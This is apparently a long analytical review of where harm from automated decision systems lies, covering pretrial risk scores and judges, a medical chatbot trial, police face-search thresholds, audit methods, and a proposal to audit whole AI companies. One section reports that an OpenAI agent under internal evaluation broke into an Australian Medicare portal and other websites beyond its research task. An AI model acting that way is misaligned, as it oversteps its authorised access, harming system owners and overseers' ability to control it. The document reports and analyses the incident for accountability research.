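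Selbst and colleagues use pretrial risk scores to illustrate the framing trap, one of the five traps they describe. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its tool, used at the recommended thresholds, will not produce a racial disparity above some limit. That guarantee covers the scores. It extends to the court's decisions about release, bail and detention only if judges use the scores as the vendor assumed.

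Suppose the tool flags 30 defendants in each of two groups of 100, so it treats the groups equally by selection rate. Judges release everyone without a flag and some of those with one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by the tool | 30 | 30 |
| Flagged, but released by a judge | 10 | 3 |
| Detained | 20 | 27 |

The detention rate in group B is 35% higher than in group A, though the tool flagged the same number in each. More generally, let *f* be the share of a group that the tool flags, *r* the share of flagged people whom judges release anyway, and *u* the share of unflagged people whom judges detain anyway. The detention rate is then

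D = f(1 − r) + (1 − f)u.

In the example, *f* is 0.3 and *u* is 0 for both groups, so the gap of 7 percentage points comes entirely from *r*, which is 1/3 in group A and 1/10 in group B. The detention rates would have been equal if judges had followed every flag, or had released a fifth of the flagged people in each group. The guarantee can hold whether judges follow the tool or often overrule it, as long as they overrule it at the same rates for both groups.

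The example shows that a vendor cannot promise that a court will treat people equally based on its software alone. The table does not show that the judges were wrong, because the ten people released in group A may have had steady jobs and families nearby, which the tool could not take into account. Finding that out requires more information about the cases, just as it does when an auditor finds unequal scores.

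### Judges with and without the score

Researchers have tested how real judges respond to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that many American courts use. It rates a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one, based on the defendant's age and eight or nine facts about criminal history, depending on how one counts them. Each jurisdiction then applies its own rules to turn the ratings into a recommendation.

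*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which court staff gave the judge the PSA only when the case number was even, so the two sets of cases were alike except for the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 of these cases. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The rates below are calculated from the two teams' published figures.

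| | Dane County, no PSA | Dane County, PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matches the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge releases without cash bail when the tool recommends it | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Judge demands cash when the tool recommends against such release | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |

Seeing the recommendation moved judges towards it by about 6 percentage points in both places. The differences between the places were far larger. In Dane County, judges were more lenient than the tool and rejected about half of its harsher recommendations even when they saw them. In Utah, judges were much harsher than the tool and demanded cash from most of the people it recommended releasing. This is not a perfect comparison of judges, because the local rules for turning ratings into recommendations differ. Still, predictions of cash bail use based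 on the recommendations alone would have been too high in Dane County and much too low in Utah.

Agreement with a tool is no sign of better decisions. To measure quality, researchers have to deal with the *selective labels problem*: when a judge demands cash, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues get round this with a neat piece of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of defendants who would commit a new crime if released without cash bail. Some of them do get such release (false negatives, FN) and the others have to post cash (true positives, TP). Likewise, the people who would not offend divide into those released without cash (TN) and those who have to post it needlessly (FP):

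FN + TP = p and TN + FP = 1 − p.

The court's records show FN and TN, because those people got the release in question. Random assignment makes *p* the same, on average, with and without the score. So if TN rises by 2 points when judges see the score, FP must fall by 2 points, even though nobody can count FP directly. The method therefore measures the change in errors but not their total number. It assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so defendants were not supposed to know whether the judge had seen it.

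The Dane County judges made no fewer errors with the PSA than without it. They required cash bail in about 25% of cases without the score and 26% with it, so the score mainly changed which defendants had to pay, not how many. The team also estimated that if the court had always followed the tool, it would have required cash bail from more people who did not need it. In this court, the judges' freedom to overrule the tool probably prevented some harm.

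Interviews help explain the modest effect. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), judges talked through sample cases aloud. They looked first at the seriousness of the charge and whether the tool had flagged a risk of violence, and some deferred to a recommendation only when it fitted their own reading of the case. One judge "pretty much disregarded the risk scores" and went to the list of risk factors underneath, using the PSA largely as a convenient summary of someone's record.

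### Kentucky's recommendation

Kentucky's experience is the closest match to the selective judge in the example. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, those who scored below 14. Judges already had the risk levels, so the main change was the recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used this change to separate the effect of advice from the effect of prediction.

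Defendants who scored 13 and 14 posed nearly the same risk, but only those who scored 13 got the recommendation. In the 2025 version of the study, Albright finds that after the change, judges waived money bail 12.7 percentage points more often just below the line than just above it. Part of that gap arose because the label also changed from "moderate" to "high" at the line, and because defendants above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both were also true before June 2011, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, a rise of about 40% on a base of 16%. Some judges may not have consulted the risk levels until the law required it, so Albright puts the effect at 30–40%.

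The likely reason is that the legislature shares the blame if a judge follows official advice and the defendant commits a crime. Information probably has little to do with it. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the scores would have found no change in June 2011, because the scoring rule was the same before and after.

The same recommendation helped some defendants more than others. In the 2024 version, Albright found that it raised the rate of bail without money by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the change, Black and white defendants with the same score had fared about equally. If the recommendation alone had decided every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because they had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

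Most of the difference was between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. Such a gap can arise even if every judge treats the Black and white defendants in their own court the same way. To find it, an auditor has to compare decisions across the state, because testing the software or searching for prejudiced individuals would not reveal it.

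Estimates of how much the reform helped defendants depend on the outcome measured. The American Constitution Society (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the pretrial release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants by 37 points. The rate rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. Albright counted decisions not to demand money, whereas the release rate includes everyone who got out, some of whom would have paid their bail anyway.

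Sentencing shows a similar pattern. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores but systematically departed from the recommendations, with no detectable improvement in public safety or the incarceration rate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that such tools have had modest effects at most. Where judges mostly sentence as they did before, much of the harm would have happened without any tool, which limits the case for blaming either the software or how people use it.

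### Medical chatbots and the people who consult them

The judges in these studies were professionals reading a short printout, whereas members of the public who consult a chatbot have to supply the facts as well as interpret the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten and said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked.

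When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. In the controller model, this means both channels were faulty. Medical exam questions would not have exposed these failures, because they come with the relevant facts already selected. Tests with simulated patients did not predict them either.

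The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully. The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. If so, a change to the software will have remedied a problem that arose in use. The trial would still be useful, because a developer who tested only the model would have seen the 94.9% figure and had little reason to change anything.

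### The match threshold in police face searches

People also shape a system when they choose its settings, before it is applied to any case. A risk tool produces a probability, and someone has to decide whether a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending counts as high risk. A lower threshold flags more of the people who will reoffend, but also more of those who will not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a normative choice because no amount of data can determine how to weigh one kind of error against the other.

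British police face the same choice when they search a national database of custody photographs for a suspect's face. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns photographs that score above a threshold. In December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, reported how often a search for someone who was not in the database produced a match. At a low threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% of those for Asian people and 5.5% of those for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

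The Guardian reported that month that police chiefs had learned of the bias in 2024 and raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. A tester would have measured a fall and then a rise in bias because the police changed a setting.

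Supporters of auditing the algorithm can fairly reply that the laboratory found all this with an input-output test, without observing any officers. But the test has to use the same threshold as the police, and a vendor's results at a stricter one would be falsely reassuring. The harm from a wrong match also depends on whether an officer dismisses it after a second look or goes to someone's door.

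### Auditing the interaction

*Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam and colleagues, 2023) adds a second experiment to the usual input-output test, in which the auditor varies what the system shows people and records how they respond. Lam and colleagues tried this on targeted advertising with 244 paid volunteers, who installed a browser extension. For a week, the extension collected the advertisements each person saw. In the second week, it paired people at random and showed each person the advertisements meant for the other. The researchers tracked views and clicks, and asked participants how interesting the advertisements were and how well they felt represented by them.

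People responded better to advertisements aimed at them, as the industry claims. But within a week they began to get used to the swapped advertisements, so some of the apparent success of targeting may come from familiarity. Collecting advertisements alone could not have revealed this. The method requires a safe way to change what people see, which is fairly easy with advertisements but much harder with bail or cancer treatment.

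Chatbots that remember their users are harder to audit, because two people may effectively be using different systems. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) criticises three assumptions in current audits: that an auditor can specify harms outside real use, that members of a demographic group experience harms alike, and that harms stay the same over time. For example, someone may at first enjoy a chatbot's suggestions of food from their own culture and later find them stereotyped. A test with a fresh account and a single prompt would miss this change.

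Cha proposes that users should be able to mark a harmful moment during a conversation, explain it if they wish, and have the mark affect what the system does next. They could also see descriptions of harm written by other people and adopt, edit or reject them. Cha objects to letting the chatbot learn each user's sensitivities by itself, because people whose views differ most from its defaults would have to endure more bad answers and disclose more about themselves before it adapted.

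This proposal has not been trialled, and Cha admits that people could misuse the reports and companies could ignore them. It also covers only *experiential* harms, which users notice and feel bad about. A participant in Bean's trial who was reassured by a wrong answer would not have noticed anything to report. Cha's method therefore complements outcome measurements like Bean's but cannot replace them.

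### Does behaviour vary too much to audit?

Auditors can run the same test on software a thousand times, but judges differ from each other and change from year to year. If a result from Dane County does not hold in Utah, it is reasonable to doubt whether audits of use can establish anything general. Research partly supports this doubt. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it and others made worse ones, partly because they were too ready to jail people with out-of-state addresses. They also cite evidence that sentencing scores lost influence over time.

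The experiment itself can affect behaviour. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate extra judges who respond to scores in different ways, and examines how much the estimated effect changes. For example, a judge who sees scores in half of all cases may start to think differently about the other half, which would make the two halves too similar and hide part of the effect.

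Variation also reduces precision. In Dane County, agreement rose by 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0, so the true figure plausibly lies between about 2 and 10. If 20 judges had shared those cases equally, the standard error for each judge would have been about 9 points, too large to detect a change of that size. Auditors of use can therefore draw conclusions about a court system much more easily than about an individual judge. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment had the same limitation but still produced strong evidence of discrimination across two cities.

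Variation can also be what an auditor needs to find. Kentucky's racial gap arose largely because some judges followed the recommendation more than others, and an auditor who treated those differences as noise would have missed the cause.

Varied users also find faults that auditors do not think to look for. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from image-captioning software. After release, users discovered that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Twitter had also tested its photo-cropping tool for bias before launch, but users noticed it favouring white faces over Black ones and tested it together, posting examples and counterexamples. Auditors can use such complaints to decide which fault to measure next, but not to estimate how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many people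 looked and found nothing.

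## The case for locating harm in the organisations that build and run the system

People who locate harm in organisations argue that management decisions lead to both faults in software and mistakes by its users. In Britain, for example, police chiefs, rather than the officers who run face searches, raised the match threshold and then lowered it again. Managers also decide what to buy, how long to test it, how many cases each worker handles and who reads the complaints. An auditor who tests the software or watches people use it may find the harm, but the managers' next decision may undo any repair.

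### Accidents in which nothing breaks

This view owes much to system safety, a branch of engineering that developed around missiles, aircraft and chemical plants. Nancy Leveson, one of its main theorists, argues that an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. A standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. Its legs most likely gave off a brief false signal as they unfolded. Some engineers knew this could happen, but the requirements for the landing software did not mention it, so the software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines in mid-air.

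Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, and the controller model that De Troya and colleagues use is based on this idea. The caseworker who supervises a matching tool is one controller. The caseworker's manager is another, who directs staff through budgets, targets and specifications and learns about their work from reports and complaints. A regulator may in turn control the organisation. Together they form a *control structure*. On this theory, an accident happens because nobody in the structure imposed a limit the system needed, or because someone acted on a false belief about what was happening at a lower level.

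Leveson built on the *abstraction hierarchy* of Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente, who studied how people operate complex industrial plants. The hierarchy describes one system at five levels. In an employment service, the top level is the purpose of getting unemployed people into suitable work. The second level contains the priorities for judging success, such as speed and fair treatment. The third contains general functions, such as matching and referral, and the fourth contains the particular tools and staff that carry them out. The bottom level contains physical details, such as the layout of a caseworker's screen. An auditor can look one level up to see why something is there and one level down to see how it works. They can therefore start with a field missing from the screen and work upwards to the purpose it would have served.

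De Troya and colleagues describe how specifications carry a purpose down through an organisation, from managers and customers to engineers and operators. Each person passes on only what the next one needs. This reduces how much everyone has to read, but someone has to judge what the next person needs. Suppose the Dutch matching tool's skills list has no entry for being unable to work nights, and the employment service cuts the benefits of people who refuse suitable jobs. The following chain of events is invented, but each step is ordinary.

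| Who | What they decide | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Caseworkers should refer more people each week | Whether people can do the jobs |
| Procurement staff | The tool must match people to jobs using the skills list | Working hours, childcare and travel |
| Systems engineer | A good match means a large overlap in skills | Whether earlier matches led to lasting work |
| Component engineer | The largest overlap goes at the top of the list | What happens to someone who turns a job down |
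| Caseworker | With ten minutes per client, refer from the top of the list | The client's reasons for refusing |

At the end of the chain, a single parent turns down a night shift and loses benefits. The ranking software would pass its tests, and the caseworker followed instructions. The service records a refusal, so managers further up the chain see a report about unwilling jobseekers and may respond with harsher penalties. An auditor who looked only at the last step would probably blame the caseworker.

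After any accident, an investigator can think of some control that would have prevented it, so the theory's diagnosis of "inadequate control" fits every case and does not identify who should have acted. The theory is more useful before an accident, when an auditor can write down the limits a system needs, for example that nobody loses benefits before a caseworker has asked why they refused a job. The auditor can then check who enforces each limit and how that person would find out if it failed.

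### How engineers divide responsibility

Real engineers describe their work in much the same way. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI to learn how they respond to guidelines that ask them to consider the harm their systems might do. The group included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals, as well as university researchers and open-source contributors. They consistently acknowledged that harm was possible, but nearly always thought that dealing with it was someone else's job.

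Few AI products come from a single team. A camera system that detects intruders at a power plant, for example, may begin as published research, which open-source developers turn into a free, pre-trained model. Another company then adapts the model to the plant's equipment, and the plant's own staff may adjust it again. This is possible because programmers divide software into *modules*, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing what is inside them. Modularity relies on information hiding, which Colburn and Shute described as the programmer's way of abstracting. Widder and Nafus argue that engineers extend this habit from code to people, and come to treat anyone who might be harmed as outside their module too.

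The engineers' answers depended on their place in the chain. A researcher near the top, who had developed a general method for improving machine-learning models, was asked about worrying uses and could think only of ways to abuse machine learning in general. One participant compared the work to building equipment that makes pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels. The participant said "I didn't make the gun" and saw no way to prevent the harm.

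An engineer halfway along the chain built machine translation demonstrations from other people's components. The engineer did not accept full responsibility for the underlying framework, which came from an open-source project, and did not expect anyone to check the demonstrations for bias. In the engineer's view, the next engineer in the chain would know about bias, and the client who deployed the service had the final responsibility.

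A technical lead closer to the users, at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients, was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers. The lead sometimes got drawn into those conversations, and the company was changing its process to prevent this. "I'm not involved, because frankly, I shouldn't be," the lead said. But the lead worried about relying on Facebook's headsets and platform, and took some comfort in knowing that the company vetted its customers.

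Widder and Nafus thought that these people were stating what they believed to be facts, not making excuses, and found them capable of seeing harm when they stepped outside their professional role. An auditor looking for bad intentions would therefore probably find none. A checklist may not help much either, because it asks each engineer to trace a piece of work to its final use, and few engineers have the knowledge and control to do that. Widder and Nafus prefer what the anthropologist Lucy Suchman calls *located accountability*, in which people start from the part of the system they can see and build working relationships with those who can see other parts.

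The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' contacts, and interviews cannot show how often this attitude leads to harm. Some of the engineers may also have been right, because nobody can list every use of a general method for training models, let alone prevent the bad ones. This is one of the better arguments for auditing organisations. If no engineer can see the whole system, the organisation has to give someone that job. But the chain often runs through several companies, and no management team controls all of it. In the power plant example, an auditor might learn more from the contract between the plant and the company that adapted the model than from either firm's internal procedures.

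### The proposal to audit whole AI companies

The largest AI developers come closer to having one management in charge, because they build their models and run many of the products themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors examine such companies as a whole. They use *frontier* to mean general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best.

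Selbst and colleagues used the term "abstraction error" about fairness. Brundage and colleagues extend it to audits that treat one component or a simplified picture as enough to assess the risk from a whole system or company. For example, a tester might examine one configuration of a model while the company deploys another, with different instructions or weaker filters. Accurate results for the first could then be misleading about the second. An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies change their models and people change how they use them. Brundage and colleagues would therefore attach conditions to each finding, and the finding would lapse once a condition no longer held.

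Those who locate harm in the organisations that build and run a system argue that risk emerges from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices. A model that behaves well in tests is still dangerous if thieves can steal it and remove its safeguards, and testing does little to prevent harm if executives can ignore a bad result when a release is due. A model can also do harm without reaching the public, because companies use their own systems internally. Auditors would therefore need access to staff, training processes and records of how the company allocates its computing power, as well as to the models.

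The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. For each, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four *AI Assurance Levels* by how much confidence they justify. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly describe a particular system. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine more of the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out significant deception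 by the company.

The proposal does not target *structural risks*, which come from the way AI changes society rather than from any one company's conduct. If many developers' products together put millions of people out of work, each developer might still pass its audit. This is a sensible limit on an auditor's job, but it means that examining companies also gives only a partial view of harm. Treating clean audits of every developer as proof that AI is safe for society would be an abstraction error on a larger scale.

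Some of the authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from the plan. But one of their main arguments gained support five months after publication, when an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a government website.

### The Medicare breach in four frames

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by a government agency called Services Australia. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The last date comes from Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

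| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |
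| 23 September | The Prime Minister tells the public | 96 |

OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In Feinberg's terms, the break-in was arguably a wrong that did little harm. It also exposed a hazard, because the weakness was still there 88 days later and someone malicious might have found it.

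In the algorithmic frame, an agent with a harmless research task went beyond what anyone had authorised. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It also lacked the safeguards that public models usually have, so tests of OpenAI's public products might not have predicted what it would do.

The operational frame includes the people who could have stopped the breach. It happened during "internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). OpenAI staff found it later in a review of billions of runs, which suggests that nobody supervising the agent noticed at the time. The portal's operators did not notice either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have become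 known without the company's email.

At the organisational level, the main problem is delay. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the incident to report it. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is better to report early with partial information. OpenAI emailed the report to an address for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of this disclosure inadequate.

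The institutional level of analysis includes the rules that govern companies. In October, the government was still considering whether to make companies report AI-related security incidents. In November, it announced plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report such incidents quickly, refusing independent checks of their models or breaching safety obligations.

The organisational frame explains the delay much better than it explains the break-in. It took 92 days for the Prime Minister's office to hear about the breach, and about nine-tenths of that time passed before OpenAI sent its email. An earlier email would have let Services Australia fix the portal sooner, but the agent would already have been inside. But OpenAI did run the agent without the usual safeguards and with access to other people's websites. An audit limited to public products would not have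 covered this agent. Auditors examining the whole company could have asked, before June, who checked what internal agents were doing and how soon the company would warn anyone they affected. It is impossible to know whether those questions would have prevented the breach.

### Good procedures and harmful results

An organisation can have sound procedures and still fail people. PM&C found that the Australian government's incident-handling processes were well designed and tested for malicious attacks, but not for an AI agent that broke in while doing research. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they were slow to consider what it meant outside cyber security. An auditor who compared those processes with accepted standards a month before the breach might well have approved them.

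The national audit office, ANAO, had already reviewed how Services Australia managed cyber incidents, and the agency had agreed to 10 recommendations. In a self-assessment that ANAO cites, 82% of federal departments and similar bodies said they had an incident response plan. The figure does not measure whether those plans would work when an unusual warning arrives in a public inbox.

The health software that Obermeyer's team studied is a harder case for the organisational view. Its vendor could have documented every step of development, and a review of those procedures might have found nothing wrong. Good records could not have replaced the team's comparison of scores with patients' health. Evidence about an organisation is often the best way to learn why a fault arose or went uncorrected, but it is a poor way to find out whether the product has one.

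Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits can become a "checkbox exercise". They would let auditors set their own criteria and stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The US Congress created that board in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose outside auditors had approved the accounts. Such measures may keep auditors independent, but good paperwork can still mislead an honest auditor. Brundage and colleagues say that model evaluations are insufficient on their own, but they do not propose to replace product tests. The health software shows that organisational reviews are also insufficient on their own.

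Australia may write a similar combination into law. According to Information Age, the government's review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose AI models engage in harmful conduct. A prosecutor would need to show both that the model had behaved harmfully and that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A company could cite thorough procedures in its defence, but could not be convicted for poor procedures alone.

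### Reproducing an organisational finding

Some organisational findings are easy to reproduce, although an auditor cannot run a company twice with a different manager. Anyone who reads the tabled emails will calculate that OpenAI took 83 days to notify Services Australia. The reasons for the delay are less certain, because an auditor has to rely on what people say about their own motives, and another interviewer might get different answers. Widder and Nafus drew their themes from transcripts, notes and weekly discussions with each other, and two other researchers could reasonably have emphasised something else.

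Confidentiality adds to the difficulty. Brundage and colleagues want audits to be transparent and reproducible "wherever feasible", but companies would share much of the evidence only in confidence. The public might see a summary or a redacted report, while executives and the board received the full one. Readers of the summary could not check the auditor's reasoning against the evidence, but they could tell roughly how thorough the audit had been from its assurance level.

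Comparing companies by how many incidents they report can mislead, because a company that searches harder finds more. Information Age reports that by October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told a parliamentary inquiry that it had looked for cases involving Australian government systems and found none, although its agents had broken into other organisations' websites. Anthropic's agents may be safer, but OpenAI said it was spending over US$500,000 a day on a search through about 50 petabytes of data. If one company has 200 incidents and finds half of them, it will report 100, while a company that has 300 and finds a fifth will report 60 and look safer. An organisational auditor could help to correct this mistake by examining how each company searches its records.

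## The case for locating harm in law, policy and purpose

An organisation can keep careful records, report its mistakes promptly and still be in a business that harms people. In *The Ethical Gravity Thesis*, Kasirzadeh and Klein (2021) imagine a programmer who works for a predatory payday lender, which makes small loans at very high interest. The lender profits from borrowers who never fully repay but do not go bankrupt, and it wants software to find them. The programmer could satisfy a fairness measure, remove race and sex from the data and publish full documentation, but the software would still trap people in debt, even if it treated different groups more equally.

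Kasirzadeh and Klein conclude that a system's purpose limits how ethical the system can be. According to their Ethical Gravity Thesis, an ethical problem that arises in a general description of a system will probably persist in every more specific one. People who work on the details can add problems but cannot reliably remove the ones they inherit. Kasirzadeh and Klein use "ethical problem" to mean bad effects, such as exploitation, whether or not anyone intended them. Like Stinson, they treat where a problem arises and who is to blame for it as separate questions.

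### Marr's levels and the payday lender

The thesis takes its levels from the neuroscientist David Marr, who used them in his 1982 book on vision to explain how people see the edges of objects. Marr began with the goal, which is to pick out edges in all sorts of light. He then chose a mathematical function that does this by finding the points where brightness changes fastest. Next he described the steps by which a brain could calculate the function with limited time and storage, and finally the nerve cells that carry out those steps.

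Kasirzadeh and Klein use the same four levels for automated decisions. The table below applies them to the payday lender, with some plausible details added, and shows which of De Troya and colleagues' frames would contain each part.

| Level | What it describes | The lender's system | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The overall goal, with the laws and customs around it | Profit from borrowers who keep paying but never finish | Organisational and institutional |
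| Computational | A mathematical version of the goal | Maximise expected interest while keeping the risk of bankruptcy low | Algorithmic |
| Algorithmic | The procedure, and how it represents the data | A method that treats each applicant as a point in a space of many features | Algorithmic |
| Implementational | The actual programs, data and logs | A model trained on the lender's past customers | Algorithmic |

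An auditor who moves from the algorithmic frame to the institutional frame considers more of the world, while one who moves from the functional level to the implementational level examines the same system in more detail. Three of the four levels therefore fit inside the algorithmic frame. The fourth, the functional level, combines business goals with laws and customs, which De Troya and colleagues keep separate. The levels have no obvious place for the people who act on a system's outputs, such as a loan officer who talks applicants out of bad loans. This gap matters because such people may be able to soften a harmful policy.

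### Why problems would pass down

Kasirzadeh and Klein give two arguments for the thesis. The *realisation argument* starts from the idea that a lower level realises a higher one if it is one of several possible ways to do what the higher level requires. Their example is putting a list of books in alphabetical order. Many mathematical functions meet this requirement, since they can differ in how they treat duplicates or non-Latin letters, and a programmer can compute each function with many algorithms. Whatever the programmer chooses, the result has to be an alphabetical list.

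The argument is easier to check if we write it with sets. Let F be the set of all possible systems that achieve the lender's goal. Let C be those that also use the chosen mathematical function, A those that also use the chosen algorithm, and I those that also use the chosen programs and data. Each choice narrows the field:

I ⊆ A ⊆ C ⊆ F.

If every system in F exploits borrowers, every system in I does too. Floridi's gradient of abstraction works in the same way.

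The logic is sound, but it depends on the claim that every way of achieving the goal is harmful. If the goal is to keep borrowers paying for as long as possible without bankrupting them, then probably every way of achieving it is exploitative. If the goal is only to make a profit from small loans, some systems in F may be harmless, and the programmer may be able to choose one. Anyone who applies the thesis therefore has to describe the goal accurately first, and a predatory lender is unlikely to disclose an exploitative goal.

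The programmer could also disobey, and the *institutional argument* covers this case. Suppose the programmer secretly adds a rule that rejects anyone who would need more than a year to repay. The software then only partly achieves the lender's goal. Kasirzadeh and Klein expect such fixes to be rare and short-lived. Software teams use tests and code reviews to catch programs that do not do what they should. Colleagues who notice the missing revenue have reason to report it, because programmers can lose their jobs and firms can lose contracts. The people who run the lender never wanted a kinder product. Even without such people in charge, ordinary norms and procedures can push a system back towards its original goal.

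Together, the arguments cover both possibilities: either the software does what the goal requires and inherits the goal's problem, or it falls short in some helpful way and someone eventually "repairs" it. The first claim is a matter of logic, but the second is a prediction about how organisations behave, so it needs evidence.

### COMPAS and the agencies that buy it

Kasirzadeh and Klein's main example is COMPAS, the risk tool that could not satisfy every measure of fairness because Black and white defendants reoffended at different rates. Kasirzadeh and Klein trace this difference to wider injustices, so on their account the developers inherited a problem that no choice of algorithm or data could solve.

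Kasirzadeh and Klein also ask why so little changed after ProPublica's investigation. In August 2020, four years later, COMPAS was still on sale and apparently in wide use. The vendor denied on its website that the algorithm was racially biased, arguing that the score does not take race into account. Kasirzadeh and Klein infer that buyers of such software found this answer good enough. These buyers are criminal justice agencies, which rarely care more about racial inequality than about the political damage if someone they released commits a serious crime. If a new version wrongly flagged fewer Black defendants but missed more reoffenders, the agencies would probably see it as defective.

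This is a plausible explanation, but a web page is weak evidence of what buyers think. Some agencies may have had long contracts or known of no better product. Kasirzadeh and Klein also conclude too quickly from the conflict between measures that no lower-level change could be effective. A court system can still decide which errors matter most to it, and a more accurate tool could make fewer errors in both groups.

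### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is better documented, from the first legal advice to the final refunds. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services used an automated system to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the system spread the person's annual income from tax records evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the averaged figure was higher, the person had to explain the difference or face a debt. Some of the payments dated back to 2010.

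Suppose someone earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The year's income is A$19,500, which averages A$750 over 26 fortnights. The system infers that the person hid A$750 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the debt is

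13 × 0.5 × (750 − 100) = A$4,225.

Under Australia's robodebt scheme, income averaging could produce a debt for someone who owed nothing, even when the arithmetic was correct. These errors affected people with irregular work, which governments had encouraged for decades. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, the policy scholar Peter Whiteford notes that Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual jobs.

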